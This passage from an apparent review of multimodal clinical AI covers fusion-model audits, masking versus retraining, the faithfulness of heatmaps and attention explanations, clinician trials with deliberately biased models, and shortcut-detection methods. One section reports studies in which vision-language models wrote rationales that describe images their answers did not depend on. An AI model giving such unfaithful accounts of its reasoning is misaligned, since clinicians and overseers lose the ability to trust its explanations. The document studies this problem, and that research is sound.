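The model then calculates two numbers for each route. The activation, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the route is expressed in this patient, whatever the diagnosis. The routing coefficient, R, measures how relevant the route is to one particular diagnosis in this patient, and the ten coefficients add up to 1. With e as the route's vector, the final representation for a diagnosis is

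d = Σ R α e

The product Rα is the route's effective weight. For example, a route with an activation of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.2 has a weight of 0.18. The route's influence also depends on the vector e, which may be large or small and may count for or against the diagnosis.

The model's AUROC averaged 0.78 across 25 conditions, against 0.75 for the best competing method. To audit the model without retraining it, the team masked a modality in the test data, switched off every route that used that modality and rescaled the remaining coefficients. Masking the notes leaves only four of the ten routes. The next table shows the effect on F1, which combines the share of cases the model detects with the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

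| Condition | All inputs | Without radiographs | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Conduction disorders | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Liver diseases | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

### Was the stroke prediction a shortcut?

Acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke, affected 7% of the patients. Without notes, the model's F1 was 0.12, about what it would get by flagging every patient. With all inputs, the route "image ← notes" carried 40% of the weight, yet removing the radiographs made almost no difference. Hooman and colleagues interpret this pattern as a possible shortcut, in which keywords in the notes happen to correlate with signals in the images.

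A simpler explanation for the drop is that an accurate model has to rely on the notes, because a chest radiograph does not show the brain and vital signs are weak evidence of a stroke. The team excluded discharge summaries, so the text left in MIMIC's notes dataset should be radiology reports. Wang and colleagues point out that these cover CT and MRI scans as well as X-rays. A head scan report that describes a blocked artery or a bleed is probably the best evidence of stroke in the data.

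The result for conduction disorders fits this explanation, since a radiologist who sees a pacemaker is likely to mention it in the report. Neither explanation has been tested. One check would be to remove the head scan reports and see whether F1 falls as far as it does without any notes.

Even if the reports are legitimate evidence, the prediction may have little clinical value. For these 25 conditions, the model received data from the whole intensive care stay, so a report may contain the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. This would be label leakage, a different problem from an accidental correlation between keywords and images.

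The 40% weight is misleading in either case. Cross-attention can carry information from the notes into the "image ← notes" route, so a large weight on that route does not mean that the radiograph influenced the prediction. Only the masking test showed this, which is a reason to doubt that routing weights alone are faithful explanations.

### Masking and retraining answer different questions

Masking a modality in a trained model measures how much that model depends on it. This can differ greatly from the result of retraining without the modality, which measures how well a model could do with the other inputs. Suppose that a radiograph and its report both show heart failure, and a fused model has learned to use only the report. Masking the report would ruin its predictions, but a model retrained without the report would learn to use the radiograph and might do almost as well as the original.

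The routing model's results for death in intensive care show how masking can mislead. Its AUROC was 0.76 with structured data alone, 0.74 with structured data and notes, 0.70 with structured data and radiographs, and 0.80 with all three. The low scores probably arise because the network was trained only on complete data, with none of its routes switched off. Adding radiographs does not make structured data less informative, and a retrained model could learn to ignore them if they did not help. Hooman and colleagues describe the combination of structured data and notes as strongly synergistic, but for this task it scored slightly lower than structured data alone.

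A hospital that wants to know what will happen when its image server fails needs the masking result for the exact model it uses. If it is deciding whether to collect a modality, it needs the retraining result. HAIM's Shapley values come from retraining, so they can inform decisions about which modalities to collect but can't show what a server failure would do. The two tests are nearly equivalent for the late-fusion mortality model because each of its networks was trained separately and works on its own.

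Retraining the routing model without notes would show whether it needed them to predict stroke. If the F1 stayed near 0.12, the structured data and radiographs would contain little usable evidence of stroke. If the F1 rose substantially, they would contain usable evidence that the original model did not use.

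## Are the explanations faithful, and do they help clinicians catch errors?

If software attributes 60% of a heart failure prediction to the radiograph, a clinician still can't tell whether the model used an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. Developers therefore add explanations within each modality, such as a heatmap over the image, highlighted words in the notes and scores for the vital signs. Vision-language models can also write out their reasons. An explanation is useful for safety only if it is faithful and clinicians can act on it when the prediction is wrong.

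### How software computes each explanation

Many heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each map would raise the score for a disease, and uses the average as that map's weight, α. At every position it adds up the weighted maps, A, and sets negative totals to zero:

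heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

If one pattern has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 at some position, and another has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.2, the total there is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. These positions form a coarse grid. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed clinicians heatmaps from a chest X-ray model whose feature maps had 7 by 7 cells, so the coloured patches over the whole radiograph were stretched from 49 numbers.

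For vital signs, one common method is integrated gradients. It moves the inputs gradually from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the patient's real values, and tracks how sensitive the score is to each input on the way:

attribution of xⱼ = (xⱼ − baselineⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the path

The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's score.

Software often explains a prediction from text by displaying attention weights, which a transformer computes anyway. A large weight does not prove that a word mattered, because the model multiplies the weight by the word's value vector. A word with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of size 0.1 contributes 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of size 2 contributes 0.6. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers changed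 a language model's attention weights without changing its predictions. Some newer methods use the size of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

Written rationales come from a language model. In Kayser and colleagues' system, the network first predicted a finding, then used the image features and the predicted label to write an explanation. It learned to write these explanations from sentences in radiologists' reports, so its training rewarded text that a radiologist might have written about the finding, whether or not that text matched how the network had reached its prediction.

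### Why separate displays do not show an interaction

A fused model might come with all three displays side by side, but these can look the same for models that work very differently. Suppose an image signal and a text signal both equal 2. One model adds them and another multiplies them. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives these results:

| Model | Score | Image attribution | Text attribution | Score if the text signal is 0 |
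|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image + text | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image × text | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second model the image has no effect without the text, but the attributions hide this, just as equal Shapley values can.

Agarwal gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a radiograph and a note. A heatmap covers a hazy area of the lung, and a second display highlights the word "cough". Both look sensible to a clinician. The model may have combined the two signs, or it may have used only the word "cough", which often appears with a pneumonia label in the training data. The clinician could wrongly conclude that the image confirmed the diagnosis.

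Scaling makes this mistake more likely. Software usually scales the colours so that the strongest point in each heatmap is bright, even if the whole image barely affected the prediction. The displays may also come from different methods, in which case a score of 0.4 for a word is not comparable to a score of 0.4 for a heart rate.

Agarwal proposes removing one modality and measuring how the explanation of the other changes. If the image heatmap changes when the note is removed, the note was affecting how the model used the image. This position paper doesn't test whether seeing these changes would help clinicians.

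The fusion method can also change the explanation. In *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the explanation scores for the same clinical variables differed between a model that concatenated its vectors and one that used cross-attention. This may not be an error, since the models may have used the variables differently. But it means a hospital can't assume that an explanation checked on one version of a model will hold for the next.

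### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If highlighted inputs determined a prediction, deleting them should damage the prediction more than deleting the same number of random inputs. In their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) ran this test on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. The data came from MIMIC-III, and the fused models combined vital signs and laboratory values, fixed traits such as age, and either nursing or admission notes.

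The team used integrated gradients for the time series and two attention-based methods for the text. They then replaced the most influential words with a mask token, or the most influential time points with zeros. The table gives the AUROC.

| Items replaced | Text: highlighted | Text: random | Time series: highlighted | Time series: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
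| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

The text highlights did find words that the model used, since random words hardly mattered. The evidence for the time series highlights is weaker. Replacing five random time points with zeros lowered the AUROC by 0.104, nearly two thirds of the drop from replacing the five highlighted ones. Much of the loss probably came from the zeros themselves, as in Caruso and colleagues' test.

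Ravichandran and colleagues infer from the larger drops that the fused model relied more on the time series than on the text. The table can't support this comparison, because the text columns come from a model that received only text. The units also differ, since one time point can hold readings of many variables but a token is at most one word.

Repetition also complicates deletion tests. Clinical notes often mention the same condition several times, and the highlights often covered several of these mentions. Deleting one mention may not change the prediction, even if the model relies heavily on the condition.

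### Plausible words and influential words

The same study also measured plausibility. A final-year medical student marked the relevant passages in 200 cases. The fused model predicted a higher risk of death than the time series model in half of these cases and a lower risk in the other half. The student's marks overlapped very little with the highlighted words, with F1 scores between 0.075 and 0.166, where 1 is a perfect match.

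Some highlighted words, such as "patient" or a time of day, had no obvious medical meaning. In one case the student marked "no melena", while the method highlighted only "melena", which has the opposite meaning. Fusion made the highlights less plausible with nursing notes (F1 fell from 0.166 to 0.124) and more plausible with admission notes (F1 rose from 0.075 to 0.133), although the two fused models used different designs.

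An implausible explanation can still be faithful. If the model ignores the word "no" in "no melena", a faithful explanation should highlight only "melena". Highlighting "no" as well would hide a serious fault in the model.

Similarly, the team's medical expert considered height and weight irrelevant to the risk of death, but removing them lowered the AUROC of the time series model from 0.80 to 0.78. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that changes in weight may track fluid balance. These values were often missing and the software had filled the gaps with defaults, so the model may also have learned which patients had not been weighed, as other models learn from missing blood tests.

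### Randomizing the weights

A second test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, usually starting at the final layer and working backwards, and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it does not depend on what the network learned. For example, a method that mainly traces edges will outline the ribs and heart whether the weights are trained or random, and clinicians may find the result convincing.

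Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. Grad-CAM passed it, but guided backpropagation, another popular method, produced nearly the same picture after the weights had been randomized. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change when the weights change and still misrepresent what the trained network uses.

### Comparing the explanation with a known cause

Researchers can also compare an explanation with something they already know about the model, for instance by hiding the part of the image that should contain the evidence. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest radiographs and five diagnoses, training models on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images showing only the lungs.

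Models trained and tested on radiographs with the lungs hidden did well even when a rectangle covered the whole lung area. Their AUROC for pneumonia was at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. A radiology resident viewing images with the lungs hidden found only two of 35 conditions. The resident's result suggests that the models mostly used something other than real evidence of disease, although some of that evidence, such as the outline of the heart, can remain outside the lungs.

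The team computed SHAP maps by covering different parts of each image and rerunning the model. The maps were partly useful. For an enlarged heart, they highlighted the heart and also pacemakers, a shortcut a person can recognise. In images without lungs, they highlighted areas at the edge with no visible reason for their influence. The team adds that a map of one image may miss a shortcut spread over the whole picture, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

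The more worrying result came from models that classified 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye as glaucoma or healthy. To check for glaucoma, doctors compare the width of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the width of the pale cup at its centre. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma.

The AUROC was 0.78 for images showing only the disc and 0.58 for images without it, and the SHAP maps highlighted the disc, so the models at first seemed sound. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in the disc-only images of glaucoma cases and left the healthy cases unchanged, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The models were evidently very sensitive to size, so a SHAP map that correctly highlights the disc does not show that they compare the cup with the disc.

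The size test used models trained on masked images, and the enlarged area also included tissue around the disc that the model had not seen in training. The test therefore gives reason to suspect that the ordinary model relies on disc size, but does not prove it. If the model does, it would affect populations unequally, because disc size varies between them. A heatmap could not reveal this reliance because it shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that location the model used.

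### Do written rationales describe what the model used?

A written explanation can name the property as well as the location, but its errors can be hard to see. Asadi and colleagues found that models described radiographs that nobody had attached. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how often such descriptions accompany answers that do not depend on the image.

They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. The first had no medical training. Other researchers had trained the second on medical text questions and the third on questions with images, both using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Each version answered 400 questions from four public sets with the correct image, with a plain grey image and with a random image from the same set.

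A program searched each rationale for new visual claims, meaning statements about the image that did not repeat the question. It detected them by words such as "visible", "left" or "irregular". In the table, unchanged answers are those that stayed the same with a random image.

| Measure | No medical training | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
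| Answer changed with the image | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Rationale made a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Visual claim and unchanged answer | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves accuracy while weakening the use of images, but on average this holds only for the version trained with images. That version answered about nine more questions in 400 correctly than the original model, which could be chance, and changed its answer on about 34 fewer when the image was altered. The version trained on text was no more accurate than the original and slightly more sensitive to the image.

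In one example, the version trained on text received a chest X-ray and a question about whether the liver was normal. Its rationale stated that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but then described the liver as normal in size and shape. The version trained with images identified the same limitation and did not describe the liver as normal.

The team uses "hallucinated visual reasoning" for cases where a model makes a visual claim but gives the same answer when the image is replaced with a random one. This measure overstates the problem because a model that reads both images correctly will give the same answer twice if both show a normal liver. Lotfinia and colleagues' same-label and opposite-label swaps avoid this problem. The 38% to 43% rate is therefore better read as how often a rationale might be unfaithful than as a count of unfaithful rationales.

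*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. An AI editor changes a single decisive detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, so that a reader relying only on the text would give a different answer. If the model keeps its original answer, the written reasoning did not determine it.

### The JAMA trial of biased predictions

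A faithful explanation reduces harm only if it helps clinicians recognise when a prediction is wrong. The largest test of this is a 2023 randomized study in *JAMA*, for which Sarah Jabbour and others from the team behind the Michigan respiratory failure model recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the results.

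Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were. According to The Hospitalist, the first two descriptions had no AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

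Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three a deliberately biased one. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases, of which each participant met only one:

- The model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.
- It always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
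- It always gave a high probability of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the radiograph.

The predictions for the other two diseases were standard. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap on the radiograph with every AI prediction, and 231 to see the predictions alone. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

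Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, but the heatmaps did not restore clinicians' accuracy.

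The task was difficult because a clinician who saw bright colours over the bones had to realise that bone density reveals age, that the model was using age in place of signs of infection, and that the pneumonia score therefore deserved less weight. The clinician also already knew the patient's age and could easily have counted it twice. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

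The trial used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians treating real patients may be more careful or more hurried. The heatmaps covered only the radiograph, which the university describes as the basis for the model's diagnosis. The clinicians had several kinds of evidence, but the explanation did not show how much a prediction depended on each.

### Text, heatmaps or both

Other studies have also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

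Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time.

The four conditions did not differ significantly over all cases. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still tended to rank the written explanations first and the heatmaps last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made the two models equally accurate.

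Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which is different from faithfulness. Wrong advice was most persuasive when it came with a highly rated written explanation. Participants then agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than they did without an explanation.

Explanations that combined text and a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when correct advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice with a poor one. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, though this could be chance. The benefit disappeared in the overall average, which includes both kinds of case, and clinicians can't choose to receive only the matching ones.

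User ratings are a poor guide to safety. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated a box around the finding plus a written report as the easiest combination to understand, with a score of 4.18, but this score does not measure whether the combination helped them notice errors.

### Showing people that the modalities disagree

A fused model could show what each modality suggests. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends telling clinicians which modality dominated each prediction, so they know where to look first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody had previously tested whether such displays help people decide when to follow a fused model's advice.

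Their experiment used second-hand cars, not patients. The 240 participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars and judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Half the participants saw only the assessment based on both, and the others saw all three. Half of each group also received written explanations.

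The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was correct 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right.

| Separate assessments | Shown to participants? | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
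| Disagree | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as confirmation, so they caught fewer errors. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference, although that was when the display should have been most useful.

Written explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, mainly because people followed correct advice more often. The explanations did not help them reject wrong advice. The four groups were right in 62% to 67% of cases, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the AI. Almost anything that made participants follow it more often would therefore have raised their scores.

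Mishra and colleagues' design may also underestimate how much a clinical display could help clinicians. In the late-fusion mortality model, disagreement between the two networks was a useful warning sign. Clinicians might learn to use such a signal, but the study's participants had no chance to learn from feedback on their decisions. The separate assessments also came from independent runs of GPT-5.1, so they did not show how much the photographs or the specifications had contributed to the combined advice.

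### Has an explanation reduced harm from a wrong fused prediction?

No study described here has shown that explanations help clinicians catch a fused model's errors. The clearest evidence about wrong fused predictions comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI that followed the design of the Michigan respiratory failure model. The software hid doubtful predictions instead of explaining them, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

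The 259 clinicians first treated three hypothetical patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw every prediction, and the other saw only those the software had not withheld. The table covers the predictions selected for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
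| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the excess unneeded treatment but not the excess missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other diseases.

In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had previously used decision support software regained their full accuracy when the predictions were withheld, but they were also older, and more of them were men and physicians. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would probably do worse.

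The study had no group that saw the wrong predictions with an explanation. A direct test would add one, using a fused model with a known fault, such as relying on a note from another patient. It would compare the number of wrong treatments with and without a display of what each modality contributed. It would also include enough correct predictions to show whether clinicians had become better at spotting errors or only more sceptical of the AI.

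Explanations have a better record as a tool for developers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted death in intensive care from a large number of MIMIC-III variables. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. A developer who finds such a variable can remove it and retest the model before any clinician sees a prediction. A doctor at the bedside has only one patient to go on and little time to work out why the score is high.

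## Which tests expose a shortcut, and can training remove it?

Developers sometimes find a shortcut by reading through a model's most influential variables. An audit searches for shortcuts systematically, and it has to start by checking where the data came from. If a nurse wrote one of the notes after the diagnosis, every later accuracy figure would be for a model that relies on information clinicians would not yet have at the bedside.

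### Six tests for a fused model

| Test, in order | Fault it detects | What it misses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace when and by whom each field was created | Information from after the prediction, or from someone who already knew the answer | Clues in fields that staff filled in on time | Timestamps and authors for every field |
| 2. Train baselines on one modality, and on metadata alone | Labels that one input or hospital routine can predict | Whether the fused model uses that route | Labelled patients and process variables |
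| 3. Test on matched patients | Reliance on the matched traits and routines | Anything nobody recorded | Enough similar patients without the disease |
| 4. Swap and contradict inputs | A modality that the model ignores, or one that overrides the rest | Which feature of the input mattered | A way to run the model on altered records |
| 5. Test by subgroup and site | Failures that an average hides | Groups that nobody thought to define | Subgroup labels and a second hospital |
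| 6. Review failures | Patterns that nobody suspected | Correct answers reached for the wrong reason | Clinicians' time and the original records |

Metadata here means facts such as the scanner, the hour, the department and the list of tests ordered. If a small model given only these inputs does almost as well as the fused model, hospital routine could explain much of the fused model's accuracy. The third test repeats the matching experiment on hip fractures. The fourth should include both same-label and opposite-label swaps. If a model has separate routes for its modalities, the auditor can also mask them.

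A hospital that buys a closed model can run all six tests on its own patients' data if the vendor lets it submit altered records and see the scores.

### The tests applied to a pneumonia model

In a hypothetical hospital, a joint fusion model estimates the probability of pneumonia when a technician takes the radiograph. Its inputs are the radiograph, the emergency notes (including the doctor's request for the image) and the vital signs. Of the 2,000 test patients, 400 have pneumonia, and the model's AUROC is 0.91.

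Tracing the fields reveals that the notes include nurses' entries from up to an hour after the radiograph, some of which mention antibiotics. The team deletes these entries and retrains the model, and the AUROC falls to 0.86. It then trains the baselines:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.70 |
| Radiograph | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.78 |
| Notes | 0.83 |
| Fused model | 0.86 |

Metadata predict pneumonia better than the radiograph does. To test whether the fused model depends on them, the auditors pair each pneumonia patient with a patient without pneumonia who has the same age group, sex, scanner, time of day and order priority. The fused model's AUROC is 0.86 with random controls and 0.77 with these matched controls. The drop shows that the model was using these variables, but 0.77 is still above chance, so it also uses other information.

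The swaps indicate that this evidence comes mainly from the notes. Among patients the model classified correctly, swapping in an opposite-label radiograph changes 9% of the answers and swapping in a same-label radiograph changes 6%, a difference of three percentage points. For the notes, the figures are 58% and 10%, a difference of 48 points.

Next, the auditors divide the 400 pneumonia patients by whether the doctor's request mentions pneumonia. The model detects pneumonia in 246 of the 280 patients whose requests mention it (88%) and in 42 of the other 120 (35%). At a second hospital, where doctors choose the reason for the examination from a short menu, the model's AUROC is 0.71.

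Finally, clinicians review the 112 missed cases. In 78 of them, the request did not mention pneumonia. A radiologist who reads those 78 images without the history sees consolidation in 45, and the image-only baseline flags 30 of the 45. The evidence was in these radiographs, but the fused model gave it too little weight. If the hospital had stopped after matching, it would have had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 without knowing that most of that performance came from the doctor's suspicion.

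### The medical algorithmic audit

No hospital can test every possible swap and subgroup, so it needs a way to choose. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general auditing framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others to medicine. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: state what the system is for and how it should affect care.
2. Mapping: follow the data into the model and the patient through the clinic, and list what could go wrong at each step.
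3. Artifact collection: gather the test data, documentation, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model.
4. Testing: review errors, test subgroups and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
5. Reflection: decide whether to retrain the system, restrict its use or withdraw it.

Mapping uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The auditors score each possible failure for severity, frequency and how easily staff would notice it, then combine the scores into a risk priority number. In the paper's worked example, severity and frequency run from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 means possible injury or death and a frequency of 4 means several times a day. The auditors left out the third score because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures.

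For the invented pneumonia model, missing a case that no doctor suspected might score 4 for severity and 3 for frequency, while an unnecessary second look at an image might score 1 and 4. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 12 and 4, so the missed cases deserve attention first. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value as a safety threshold.

The worked example was a hip fracture model from Adelaide, probably a version of the one that passed Badgeley and colleagues' matching test. Its overall error rate was 2.5%. The auditors noticed that many of the errors involved patients with deformed hips or Paget's disease, which distorts bone. They then labelled every abnormal hip in the data and found an error rate of 50% in that group. Matching could not have revealed this fault, because the model was failing on unusual anatomy rather than relying on hospital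 routine.

The audit also found that the model detected a smaller share of fractures at the preset alarm threshold (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Holding artificial intelligence to account*, 2022). AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it can stay high even when this happens.

Subgroup tests can also confirm a suspected shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later radiographs. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.94 in images with drains and 0.77 in images without them. The overall AUROC of 0.87 did not show this difference. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar drop in performance on two public collections after excluding images with drains.

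Subgroup results need care because subgroups are often small. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups of a sound model at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that need confirmation in a larger sample.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist to audit their AI systems regularly. Liu and colleagues add that few clinicians have the necessary training.

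### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Unlike matching, which changes the patients, shortcut testing changes the model and keeps the patients the same. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a model that encoded a patient's age to different degrees, and checked whether fairness changed with the degree of encoding.

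The model detects effusion, or fluid around the lung, in radiographs from a public collection. From the encoder's vector, one output layer predicts effusion and a second predicts age. With θ for the encoder's weights, L for the error on each task and η for the step size, each training step is

change in θ = −η (∂L_effusion/∂θ + λ ∂L_age/∂θ)

A positive λ trains the encoder to keep information about age, while a negative λ trains it to discard the information the age layer uses, a technique called gradient reversal. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using five random starts for each of 25 values of λ.

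They measured how much age information remained by freezing each encoder and training a new layer to predict age from its vector. Predictions from the ordinary model (λ = 0) were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

Unfairness here means how quickly the rates of true and false alarms change with age. A value of 0.02 means the odds of an alarm change by about 22% per decade of age. If unfairness falls as age information is removed, the model was using age as a shortcut. The table gives the rank correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age. That error rises as age information is removed, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut.

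| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, cases made 11 years older than the rest | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin images | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected answer when the team strengthened or removed the link between age and disease. It also showed that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, average unfairness was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the skewed data.

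Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model's unequal performance across ages probably does not come from a shortcut. This negative result is weak because the acne model's correlation is close to the one they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train. They acknowledge that the test indicates whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does.

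In a separate experiment on enlarged hearts, models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47). The chest experiments used only images. In a fused model, the second output layer could take the joint vector as input instead, which would also cover age information from the notes.

### Combining detectors with ShortKit-ML

Training 125 models is expensive, and a hospital can't do it with a closed one. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer free software that needs only the vectors a model produces, called embeddings, with each patient's label and attributes. It looks for

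I(E; A | Y) > 0

which means that the embedding E carries information about an attribute A, such as sex, even among patients with the same label Y. One detector trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embedding. Others look for clusters, or compare predictions between groups. The software has more than 20 detectors, of which the team benchmarked 13.

The first test used artificial embeddings with a known difference between two groups. When the difference was 0.2 standard deviations, five of 12 detectors raised an alarm, and when it was 0.8 or more, eight did. But three detectors also raised an alarm every time there was no difference. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms but also meant missing the 0.2 difference.

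Across seven encoders, six to eight of the 13 detectors found patient sex encoded in the embeddings of CheXpert chest radiographs. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count is three to five out of ten. Probes never flagged race, although several other detectors did, so an audit that used only probes might have missed it.

Counting alarms can also understate a strong signal. In MIMIC embeddings from the RAD-DINO encoder, a probe identified sex almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99), yet only six of the 13 detectors raised an alarm. The same detectors flagged age and race for every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the detectors' yes-or-no thresholds.

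An alarm means that a model could use the attribute, not that it does. Cajas and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The software includes six repair methods, but the paper reports no results for them and leaves multimodal embeddings to future work. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) has since examined shortcuts in a vision-language model.

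### Why dropping a field may fail

The simplest repair is to delete the field that causes the shortcut. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) measured how well a network could recover such information from the radiograph. In Michigan patients with acute respiratory failure, it identified sex with an AUROC of 0.96, obesity with 0.91 and a pacemaker with 0.97. The AUROC for age was only 0.72 in this small group, but it was 0.90 in MIMIC and 0.95 in CheXpert.

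Suppose that, in a hypothetical training set, half of the patients are older, and 80% of the older patients have heart failure but only 20% of the younger ones do. A model that simply predicts heart failure for older patients is right 80% of the time. The developers delete the age field, but the radiograph still reveals the age group correctly in 90% of patients. If those errors are unrelated to heart failure, the same shortcut is now right

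0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time

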